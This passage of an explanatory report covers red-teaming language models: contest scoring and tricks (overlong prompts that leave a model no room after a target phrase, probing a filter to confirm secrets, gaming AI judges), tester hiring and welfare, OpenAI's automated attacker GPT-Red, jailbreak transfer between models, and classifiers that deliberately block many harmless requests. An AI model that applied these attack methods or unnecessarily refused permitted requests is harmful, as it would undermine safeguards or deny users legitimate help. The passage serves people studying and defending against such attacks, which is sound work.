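where d was the difficulty of the challenge, from 1 to 10. The organisers deducted points for length to encourage short, robust attacks. They doubled the score for ChatGPT because it had been the hardest target in their tests.

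The bonus for beating ChatGPT worked against the rule that rewarded short prompts. N is 100,000 in the paper's formula and 10,000 in its worked example, but with either value the bonus was worth far more than brevity. With N at 10,000, a 4,000-token prompt that beat ChatGPT earned 12,000 points for each unit of difficulty, while even the shortest prompt for another model earned less than 10,000.

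ChatGPT often printed the required phrase and then added more text, which didn't count as a success. One team found that an extremely long input left the model no room to add anything after the phrase. The discovery led to a jump in scores, and the organisers think it also explains why prompts became much longer during the contest. Prompts got shorter near the deadline, as players trimmed their entries for the last few points.

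Money and points also affected which models people attacked. The organisers had expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was well known, had fewer defences than ChatGPT and was the default choice. Players sent it 55,854 prompts in the practice area, compared with 276,506 for ChatGPT and 227,801 for FLAN-T5, a Google model with its own $2,000 prize. These counts mostly reflect the prize structure, so they are weak evidence of how attackers choose targets elsewhere.

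SaTML's rules encouraged patience. Teams could first study each defence in as many unscored conversations as they liked. In the scored part, they started with 1,050 points for each defence and lost 50 for every conversation they opened, so 21 conversations reduced the score to nothing. The first team to extract a secret earned a bonus of 200 points, as much as it would save by using four fewer conversations. Each successful extraction also cut the value of that defence by 15 per cent for everyone. For a defence that two teams had broken, a team that got there first in three conversations scored

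(1,050 − 150 + 200) × 0.85² ≈ 795

A team playing for points would do its trial and error in the unscored part and begin the scored part with a nearly finished attack. It would be working more like a careful attacker than a hobbyist experimenting in a chat window.

The 2025 agent challenge rewarded speed as well as the number of successes. Kameron tied for first place with 924 breaks and came fourth on speed. Since 924 is 44 × 21, the leaders may have broken all 44 scenarios on 21 of the 22 models, leaving only speed to separate them. Wyatt Walls, another strong player, told readers that "the competition was a race" and that his prompts were not best practice, only good enough to work. Prompts written in such a hurry may contain a lot of unnecessary text, which beginners who study them could copy along with the technique.

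At its small DEF CON contest in 2025, Gray Swan dropped the prizes for speed because players got the link from stickers handed out at the convention, and some would find a sticker before others. It instead offered four $250 prizes, for an elegant attack, a persuasive one, a wildly creative one and the one that used the fewest tokens. It also banned scripts and bots. With so little money at stake, these rules probably appealed mainly to people who wanted to impress the judges.

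### Persuading the judge instead of the model

Scoring can be unfair even when the goal is exact. For the first three weeks of Lakera's trial, a bug put a wrong password next to the real one in one version of the level with the long instruction. A player could have beaten the defence, typed in the wrong password and concluded that the attack had failed.

Scoring is harder when success means harmful or misleading text, because a program can't just look for a phrase. In the 2025 agent challenge, an AI system judged submissions first, and players could appeal to human experts. When the organisers later chose attacks for a permanent test collection, they filtered them with a stricter AI judge, which evidently excluded some that had earned points.

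Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and an AI judge to score its visible reply from 0 to 10. A reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. They took this threshold from earlier contests and did not test it on the new data. They also removed the attacker's text from the conversation before the judge saw it, which should have made it harder for players to inject instructions into the judge.

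Players in that contest had read the agent's reply before they submitted it, yet about seven in eight submissions failed. In HackAPrompt, where anyone could see whether the reply contained the required phrase, most entries succeeded. Some players must have misunderstood the criteria. Others may have submitted doubtful cases, hoping the judge would wrongly accept them. If the judge had wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the failures, it would have added about 590 false successes, or 7 per cent of all recorded successes. Players can see which of their submissions pass, so they can learn what the judge accepts as well as what defeats the agent.

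Gray Swan's rules for the DEF CON contest required the model, not the player's prompt, to supply most of the harmful content, and excluded parodies. Without such rules, a player could write the forbidden text, ask the model to repeat it and claim a success.

The mobile industry body GSMA used human judges in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. Participants had 25-minute sessions with each model, and three randomly assigned judges voted on every completed task. If each judge was wrong 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Majority voting would help much less if the judges misread the rules in the same way. The method suits small events, because three people can't review hundreds of thousands of attempts.

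Players who find an advantage in the scoring rules sometimes also learn something about security. At SaTML, each team had ten guesses per secret. Some teams noticed that a defence behaved differently when the real secret appeared in a reply, and used this to check their answers without using up a guess. The filter meant to protect the secret was confirming it, which could also happen in a real product.

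### Passwords, set phrases and real misuse

Contest organisers often choose harmless goals so that nobody produces anything dangerous. Schulhoff and colleagues argue that a player who can force a model to print an arbitrary phrase might also be able to force it to print something toxic. This is plausible for prompt injection but less convincing for jailbreaks, since developers have no reason to train a model against printing a harmless phrase. Toyer and colleagues had mixed success when they tried Tensor Trust attacks on commercial chatbots.

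Players also develop tricks that suit only the game. Debenedetti and colleagues note that many of the attacks and defences in their contest were designed for six-character strings. A player can disguise a string that short, or extract it one character at a time, without losing any of it. These methods would work poorly for a long set of instructions, which a criminal also needs to be correct. Players never have to judge the quality of an answer, because a password is either right or wrong.

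The agent contests are closer to real attacks, but they give players a lot of help. Players in the indirect injection contest could see the whole conversation they were planting text in and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to find out or guess this information. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any classifier safeguards, so players practised against the model alone. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable a model is to a single planted message.

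Nearly all these contests also allow huge numbers of attempts. Pfister and colleagues estimated that ending a Gandalf session after three blocked prompts, together with the combined defences, would have stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that no single defence had caught. The rule would also have locked out some innocent users whose requests looked suspicious. Players who train with unlimited retries never have to succeed within the first few attempts, although attackers willing to open new accounts may not need to.

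Contestants usually need only one success, which may be partly luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of winning attacks on the same models, many failed. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts that worked only some of the time. A single success may be enough for someone who wants to steal one file, but someone explaining a weakness to a developer needs to know how often the attack works. The judges at DEF CON asked for that information in 2024.

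Despite these faults, contests produce attacks that adapt to the defence. A speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that standard tests give a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. The speaker was promoting Gray Swan's contests, but the results Ye and colleagues report from late 2025 support the argument.

### Harder contests and a smaller pool

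Gray Swan's first public contest, in September and October 2024, focused on chatbots. Gray Swan counted 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts against 25 models and competed for $40,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, later recalled that players jailbroke some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever players could usually jailbreak them within about a day. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

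Fredrikson was speaking to Kahn (2026) for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, a Fortune article about the company's redesigned platform, which opened on 20 October 2026. Gray Swan launched the platform with its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections and added new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes.

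The work had become more technical in the two years between these contests. Models had grown much more robust, and companies were using them as agents. A player might now have to plant hidden text on a web page or post an image to a forum, then get an agent to come across it. Such an attack takes more expertise than typing to a chatbot, and Fredrikson said fewer people were now both able and willing to do it. The community's Discord channel still had about 15,000 members, but he thought the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people interested.

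He also said that the field was still open to people without a technical background, and that an undergraduate in any subject could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience. The new platform offers certificates for completing training and easier challenges that run between the big contests. Gray Swan had tried something similar before, with weekly exercises that its *Proving Ground* describes as preparation for its prize contests.

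Fredrikson has a commercial reason to be encouraging, since his company needs a steady supply of attackers, but his two statements are compatible. A beginner may learn the skill fairly quickly and still lose interest before reaching the harder scenarios, where a day's work can end without a single success. The lawyer from Melbourne began when someone could reach the top of the table through persistence and skill with words. For a newcomer in late 2026, the beginner challenges come closest to those conditions, while the $300,000 is for people well beyond that level.

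## From hobby to paid work

Prize money is an uncertain income, and companies that test their models regularly can't rely on contests alone to supply testers. When choosing testers, they have to judge a skill that even practitioners struggle to describe. Some employers have hired large numbers of untrained people and looked at what they produced. Others recruit from contests, pay for each weakness reported, or seek out specialists in a language or subject.

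### Crowdworkers in 2022

Anthropic was paying members of the public to attack its models before ChatGPT's release. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of 324 people in the United States. The company found 307 of them mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The researchers did not know what expertise they had.

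Each worker chose a topic, wrote a short description of the planned attack and then chatted with a model, usually for up to four turns. At every turn the model produced two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Afterwards the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the choices between replies to train a second model to score how harmless a reply was.

On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, earning $15 to $19 or more. California's minimum wage was $15 at the time. Upwork freelancers got $20 an hour. Payment by the set encouraged some people to work quickly and without much thought, reusing one sentence with a word or two changed each time.

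About 50 people wrote roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks. The people who wrote the most weren't necessarily the best, so the researchers estimated effectiveness separately from output, using the harmlessness scores of the replies each person obtained, and found that some people were particularly effective. A company that hires this way pays for many mediocre attempts, but it gets a record of who is good at the work, which CVs wouldn't have provided.

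The crowd also missed role-play attacks. Anthropic staff, experimenting informally, found that a model would misbehave if they asked it to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues give this as an example of an attack missing from their published collection, yet role-play became hobbyists' favourite method within months of ChatGPT's release.

An employer also has to decide what counts as good work. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks and rated their success. Agreement among their ratings and the attackers' own was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement only to 0.49.

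### Prizes, bounties and invitations

Contests give employers better evidence of skill because everyone attacks the same targets under the same rules. When Gray Swan held its first public contest in 2024, Dziemian promised winners prize money and priority consideration for jobs and internships at the company. The certificates that Gray Swan introduced in October 2026 might give employers similar evidence about people who rank lower, but they are too new for anyone to know whether their holders make better testers.

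Few contestants could live on their prize money. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* profiles Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment. He began jailbreaking models for fun, partly because he had never fully supported AI and found it funny to watch a model fail. In almost a year, he competed in more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's Arena and made $10,000. Over that time, he came to think the testing mattered because anyone could now use very strong models.

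Bettridge earned about $10 a challenge. If each one took him half an hour, he made $20 an hour, the same rate Anthropic paid workers on Upwork in 2022. He already had a job in security, so his career shows how a hobby can become a second income, but it is weaker evidence of how someone without a technical background gets hired.

Contests get sponsors many attempts for little money. In the 2025 agent challenge, sponsors paid $171,800 in prizes for about 1.8 million attempts, or roughly 10 cents each, not counting the cost of running the event. An equal split would have given each participant about $90.

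Bug bounty programs pay researchers for each finding. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers between July 2025 and June 2026, with a top reward of $200,000. The average was about $36,000 a person, down from about $49,000 the year before, when 344 people shared $17 million. These totals cover all of Microsoft's products, so they don't show how much people earn for attacks on language models. However, Microsoft included its AI assistant Copilot among the targets of Zero Day Quest, a bounty contest with a live event at its Redmond campus in spring 2026.

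Bounty hunters can also work for a long time without reaching the goal, as they did in Anthropic's trial of its prototype classifiers.

| Work | What earned the money | Documented pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, 2022 | Finishing five conversations | $7.50 to $9.50 |
| Upwork, 2022 | Time worked | $20 an hour |
| Agent challenge, 2025 | Results in the contest | $171,800 among nearly 2,000 people |
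| Arena challenges, one player | Results in the contests | $10,000 in almost a year |
| Microsoft bounties, 2025–26 | An eligible report on any product | Over $20 million among 562 people |

Of these, only the crowdwork paid people whether or not they found anything.

Other testers get in by invitation. OpenAI has used outside testers since 2022, and *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sets out the decisions this involves, including whom to choose, how much access to give them and what guidance they need. Governments also employ testers, for example at the British and American AI institutes.

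Microsoft set up a more formal arrangement, the External Red Team Alliance, in July 2026. Siva Kumar (2026) of the company's AI Red Team announced it on 27 July in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. One part consists of unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, so Microsoft doesn't direct the research towards its own products. The other is a network of specialists who will take part in the testing themselves. Microsoft wants people who understand a particular kind of attack, language, culture or technical field that its own staff may not fully cover.

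The announcement gives no sums, contract terms or confidentiality rules. An unrestricted gift presumably leaves a lab free to publish its findings, but a specialist who tests an unreleased system may have to accept stricter terms.

### Writers, engineers and specialists

July AI opens a job advertisement, *AI Red Teamer*, by asking for "writers, storytellers and creative thinkers". This makes sense because the work often depends on argument and fiction. But one advertisement can't show how many employers want such people, and research on those who do the work suggests they are a more technical group.

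For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of attacks for testing models. All 22 had a background in computer science; 15 were doctoral students and one was at high school. The researchers found candidates through public datasets and papers, which favours academics. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed to an interview, compared with 19 of the other 60.

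Several had become interested the same way hobbyists do. One had seen Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another had come across anonymous users discussing how to "tame" a chatbot. A third had entered a red-teaming competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and expanded that work into larger research projects.

The interviewees' training affected what they thought the job was. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts, and valued a high success rate, wide coverage and variety. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content. For many hobbyists, rewriting prompts is the whole craft, but one interviewee didn't much like research that was "all about rewriting prompts" because he felt it contributed little technically.

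Nineteen of the 22 people worked only with single messages, although attacks often succeed more easily over a conversation. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming. One of them pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate. An employer who hired only from this group would get people who can produce and sort attacks in bulk, but would still need someone to judge which answers were dangerous.

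For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 who moderate content, label data or do red teaming. The workers thought the job required resilience, empathy, knowledge of harmful subjects and an ability to recognise coded language. They also said applicants should be honest with themselves about what material they could tolerate.

### Testing inside a company

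For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of experience. One said he began his working day by reading about new threats, then planned tests with colleagues, set up a test environment and ran the attacks. Afterward he wrote a report suggesting repairs, which a hobbyist doesn't have to do.

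Some of these jobs allowed little creativity. At one social media company, an AI system wrote comments under users' posts, and four people each monitored it for a different set of keywords. A government project gave an outside expert a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, and he wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them.

Other employers wanted originality but struggled to get it. One manager told testers to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online. An interviewee thought testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model became less creative, because they looked where the training led them to expect faults. Another said his company recruited aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers.

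Testing often came after developers had finished the software, when a serious finding was expensive to act on. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win. When another team broke into the system behind a weather-forecasting product and exposed a flaw that the defenders couldn't repair, furious managers ordered the testers to stop.

The testers also tended to be junior. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, and in a government project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and personal referrals in one country, so their study can't show how common such treatment is. It does show that an employee's success may annoy the people in charge, whereas in a contest every success counts in the attacker's favour.

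### Records, scales and secrecy

Paid testers have to leave records that other people can use, whereas most hobbyists kept no systematic notes. In an early example, Anthropic required plans and ratings from its crowdworkers. Developers need these records to reproduce a failure, decide how urgent it is and check whether a later model still has it.

Deciding how urgent a failure is requires ranking harms, and people rank them differently. One of Alvarado Garcia's interviewees filled most of his dataset with requests about illegal activity because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from an existing collection because he disagreed with how its makers had labelled them. A third, working abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law there differed from the law at home.

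A jailbreak can also look more dangerous than it is. If a model answers a question about bomb-making with instructions that wouldn't work, a hobbyist may post the reply as a success. A professional has to decide whether to record it as harmful because the model complied, or harmless because the instructions wouldn't work.

Employers and researchers often leave these decisions to software because there is too much to read. One interviewee helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Some of the researchers used language models as judges, but one complained that a judge could score the same prompt differently on different runs. A severity score may therefore be less precise than it looks. The same researcher used three automatic evaluators with different criteria to make his results more robust.

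Secrecy is the biggest change from the hobbyists' way of working. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations encourage, and sometimes require, testers to keep the weaknesses they find confidential. Ganguli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most organisations have strong reasons not to share such findings, which can be offensive and embarrassing, but they still released their own collection. Pliny objected to Anthropic's bounty partly because its data was closed.

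Confidentiality may make it harder to build a career. A hobbyist can point to public posts and a contestant to a ranking, but an employee may not be allowed to show a new employer their best work. Independent researchers, by contrast, lack permission from the company whose model they are testing. OpenAI flagged one academic lab for breaking its terms of use and banned it from its programming interface. The lab had been generating harmful content for a red-teaming study, much as OpenAI's own testers do.

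### The strain of playing the attacker

A red teamer may spend hours getting a model to produce racist abuse or descriptions of violence, and must then read the results closely enough to report them. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people in mid-2023, nine of whom were red teamers. The red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with such content. Their median stretch was 1.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole group.

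Across the whole group, people with more exposure tended to sleep worse. The correlation was 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for unbroken hours, which statistically account for about 13 and 18 per cent of the variation in sleep quality, respectively. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. A survey like this can't establish that the content caused the bad sleep, and the group included only nine red teamers, too few to assess separately.

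According to the interviews, a burden more specific to red teaming was that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at it. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there used language, then shared that with the team. Another found using a prepared list of prompts reassuring because someone else had come up with them.

Pendse and colleagues argue that red teaming differs from content moderation because a moderator reads what other people have made, while a red teamer helps to create it, often by imitating someone who wants to do harm. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew wasn't real. Participants still showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones when the character communicated only in text. The experiment makes short-term stress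 among red teamers plausible, but it isn't evidence of lasting harm.

Pendse and colleagues look for remedies in occupations that share part of the job. Actors play harmful people, mental health professionals have to come to terms with their own role in possible harm, conflict photographers document harm, and content moderators see it repeatedly. Pendse and colleagues rely on these comparisons because there is little direct research on red teamers' mental health. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes the shortage, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes the research as limited.

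Working conditions probably matter a great deal. Anthropic's crowdworkers generally enjoyed the task in 2022. The company had warned them about the content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers of other people's attacks could preview the text and skip it, and they had a shared chat channel with the research staff. In a survey after every ten tasks, they reported few negative emotions. But the survey was optional, and anyone upset by the work could have left before reaching it.

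Most of the companies in Ren's study offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said employees had to take responsibility for their own mental health. Another said her managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men who were uncomfortable with it changed jobs or left. The managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit.

Even when employers offer help, testers may not use it. Everyone in Zhang's survey had access to professional support such as therapy, and 72 per cent had used it, compared with five of the nine red teamers. In a group that small, the difference amounts to one or two people.

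Workers can avoid some of the strain by turning down a task, but only if they are told about the risks beforehand. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that workers, task designers and crowdwork platforms have different expectations about how to communicate those risks. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance for external red teaming recommends informed consent, fair pay and mental health resources. Informed consent is difficult in this job because nobody knows in advance what the model will produce.

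### GPT-Red and the work left for people

Software that automatically attacks models was once a poor substitute for human testers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes tools that often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. In a 2024 talk for the OpenAI Forum, Lama Ahmad stressed that human evaluation was still essential for identifying nuanced risks.

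OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (15 July 2026) describes a much stronger automated tester, a language model that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, as a human attacker does. OpenAI built it because exercises with people take a long time to design and run, and can't supply enough varied attacks to train a model on.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use so that attackers can't benefit from it.

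OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues had studied. In scenarios different from those in its training, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 84 per cent of the time, and human red teamers 13 per cent. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office.

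OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part in the comparison, or how many attempts each side made. If every scenario were equally hard and each round of attempts independent, someone with a 13 per cent chance of success per round would have about an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 13 rounds. GPT-Red's advantage could therefore come from better attempts, more attempts or both. An employer may not care which, since a program that finds weaknesses by making many attempts is still useful.

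GPT-Red has an advantage in tasks with a clear rule for success. Each of its training scenarios specified what the attacker could control and what counted as a successful attack. Such a rule is much harder to write for offensive or misleading text, as disagreements among Anthropic's reviewers show. A company still needs people to decide which harms to test for and to judge unclear cases. OpenAI says it will use GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testers.

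Other companies were still paying human attackers after GPT-Red appeared. Twelve days later, Microsoft announced its alliance to find people with knowledge its own staff lacked. In October, four of OpenAI's competitors funded the prizes in Gray Swan's contest for indirect prompt injections, the type of attack on which GPT-Red had outperformed people. Those companies can't use GPT-Red, and even a company with a good automated tester might want attacks its tester doesn't produce.

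Human testers can also use AI. Eleven of the red teamers in Ren's study had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on those available, which some described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One, who was short of convincing misinformation for his tests, found a narrower use for AI. He had ChatGPT rewrite each example in many versions, and the rest of his team adopted the method. The interviews took place before GPT-Red, so opinions may have changed.

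Automation may leave people with the more unpleasant part of the job. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes this happening in data labelling, where companies automate routine tasks and increasingly give people complex and sensitive ones, including simulating harmful behaviour. If red teaming follows the same course, employers will have less need for people who can patiently vary a prompt 100 times and more for people who can judge disturbing or ambiguous replies. Better tools might eventually do some of this judging too, but one of Ren's interviewees pointed out that people first have to label the harmful content used to train those tools.

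## What the record of attacks shows about model weaknesses

By late 2026, people had been attacking chat models for four years, and automated systems had begun to do so too. Many of the findings applied to only one prompt and one version of one model, and soon went out of date. Together, though, they help show whether jailbreaks exploit faults in single models or in language models generally, and whether newer models are harder to break.

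### Attacks that work on several models

The record contains many attacks that transfer, meaning they work on a model other than the one they were developed on. Jailbreaks that hobbyists wrote for ChatGPT in 2023 also worked on Google's PaLM 2. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers attacks that researchers found on small open models and that then worked on leading commercial ones. But attacks often fail to transfer. For example, the persona that worked best against GPT-4 had no success against Claude v1.3.

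Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when an attack will transfer from one model to another. They used 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They combined 33 known kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each model. Another model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request.

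They called a prompt's average score its strength and its highest score its success. If a prompt draws nine refusals scored 0 and one detailed answer scored 0.9, its strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9. A tester who collected a single reply would miss the detailed answer nine times out of ten.

They also measured how alike two models are internally. As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, from which it produces its reply. The researchers recorded each model's representations of 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. They then compared two models with the formula

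similarity = neighbouring pairs found in both models ÷ neighbouring pairs found in either

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, their similarity is 50/150, or one third. Because the prompts were harmless, how each model learned to refuse should have little effect on this measure.

A prompt's strength on one model helped predict whether it would succeed on another, and the prediction was better when the models had more similar representations. It was good for every pair of very similar models and for some dissimilar pairs, so models can share weaknesses even when their representations are not similar by the measure used.

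The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens as models grow. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama, so this is weak evidence about the much larger commercial systems.

Similar models might also share weaknesses because their developers trained them to refuse in similar ways. To test whether similarity itself helps attacks transfer, the researchers trained models from one family to imitate the harmless replies of models from another. The imitators never saw how the other models responded to harmful requests, yet the models' representations became more alike and attacks transferred better. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in their safety training.

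They tried this on only three pairs of models, but the result is better evidence than the correlation alone. It is also consistent with mismatched generalisation. Two models that represent a cipher in the same way will probably have the same weakness if neither developer's safety training covered it. A developer who blocks one prompt may therefore be fixing only one instance of a weakness that other companies' models share.

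### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading companies' models for years, so its staff can compare old safeguards with new ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work there, Davies (2025) said the team had broken every model it tried. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which he describes as repeatable ways of getting accurate, harmful help over many exchanges, so a single toxic reply doesn't count.

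The time this takes has risen sharply, although it varies a great deal.

| What the team compared | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes (older) | Over 7 hours (newer) |
| One model, by subject | About 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

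The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 also reports the increase from minutes to hours, which UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts at roughly 40-fold. Davies called time a rough measure. His team broke the older model in ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, while some of the seven hours on the newer model may have gone into finding a new attack. Anyone who later obtained that attack might have needed only minutes. But the team's methods had improved in the meantime, so with its earlier skills it would presumably have taken even longer to break the newer model.

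An attacker's costs can also be measured in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to find what it would cost to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while FAR.AI did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Breaking those two may still be possible, but the cost is unknown.

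Hours of expert time will become a less useful measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that Zhu and colleagues later tested, could find universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

### Effort more than intelligence

Davies has seen little sign that smarter models understand what an attacker is doing and decline. Some people expected they would when he entered the field. Using results from a contest that the institute ran with Gray Swan, he compared models' resistance to attack with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores resisted slightly better, but the scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

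GPQA is a narrow measure of intelligence, and Davies himself called it flawed. The comparison by subject is more convincing because it concerns a single model, whose intelligence was the same whatever the team asked about. Attacks still took about 30 times as long in biology as in other subjects. Davies attributes the difference to the separate classifiers and extra training that the company devoted to biology.

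Uneven investment in safeguards also helps explain why public evidence about jailbreaks seems contradictory. A company can truthfully report that its model strongly resists requests about biological weapons while users post genuine screenshots of the same model producing vile content on another subject, because different safeguards cover the two subjects.

Greater ability may still help a model in some ways, for instance by letting it notice where a long conversation is heading. But it also lets the model read more ciphers, and its developers then have to guard against attacks written in them.

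### What classifier safeguards have withstood

Anthropic has put much of its effort into classifier safeguards. In the trial of its prototype, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it puts only a loose limit on how rare such jailbreaks are. If people discover them at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is

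P(none) = e^(−3,000r)

If attackers discovered one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average, the trial would have had only a 5 per cent chance of finding none, so the true rate was probably lower. At one per 5,000 hours, that chance rises to 55 per cent, so the trial could easily have found none. At that rate, 100,000 hours of attempts by the public would produce about 20 universal jailbreaks. The calculation assumes that all attackers are equally good, but a few are far better than the rest.

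Willison notes that Anthropic published further work on these classifiers in January 2026. In June the company released Fable 5 with classifiers aimed at cyberattacks and other misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company added that it didn't think perfect resistance was currently possible for any model.

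Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic set Fable 5's to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. If a classifier stops only requests that look clearly dangerous, a dangerous request in mild language gets through. If it also stops the mild ones, attackers have to make their requests look very innocent, but people with harmless requests have to do the same. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating.

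### Scale AI's test of 1,849 prompts

A test by the data company Scale AI suggests how much models' safeguards against hacking now differ. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts in September 2026. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the replies and counted one as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

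The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44 per cent of the prompts (about 810). Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16 per cent, and the best two did so on less than 1 per cent (at most 18 prompts each).

A few errors by the judge can't explain a gap this large, but it is easy to read too much into the low figures. Each prompt was a single message, and Cisco found that attacks succeeded several times as often over a conversation. The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker can revise one after a refusal. Scale AI sells red teaming, so it benefits when customers think models need it. A low violation rate also doesn't measure how often a model turns away legitimate users, which Oathout and colleagues count as a failure.

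For the open-weight model, 44 per cent may understate the problem. Anyone who has a model's parameters can alter them to remove its refusals, and Davies has seen much less progress against this kind of attack. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker who is refused by a closed model and switches to an open-weight one may therefore miss out on only the most recent advances.

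### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026, a government and a company disagreed about whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 was dangerous at all. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got Fable 5 to repair code it had refused to review.

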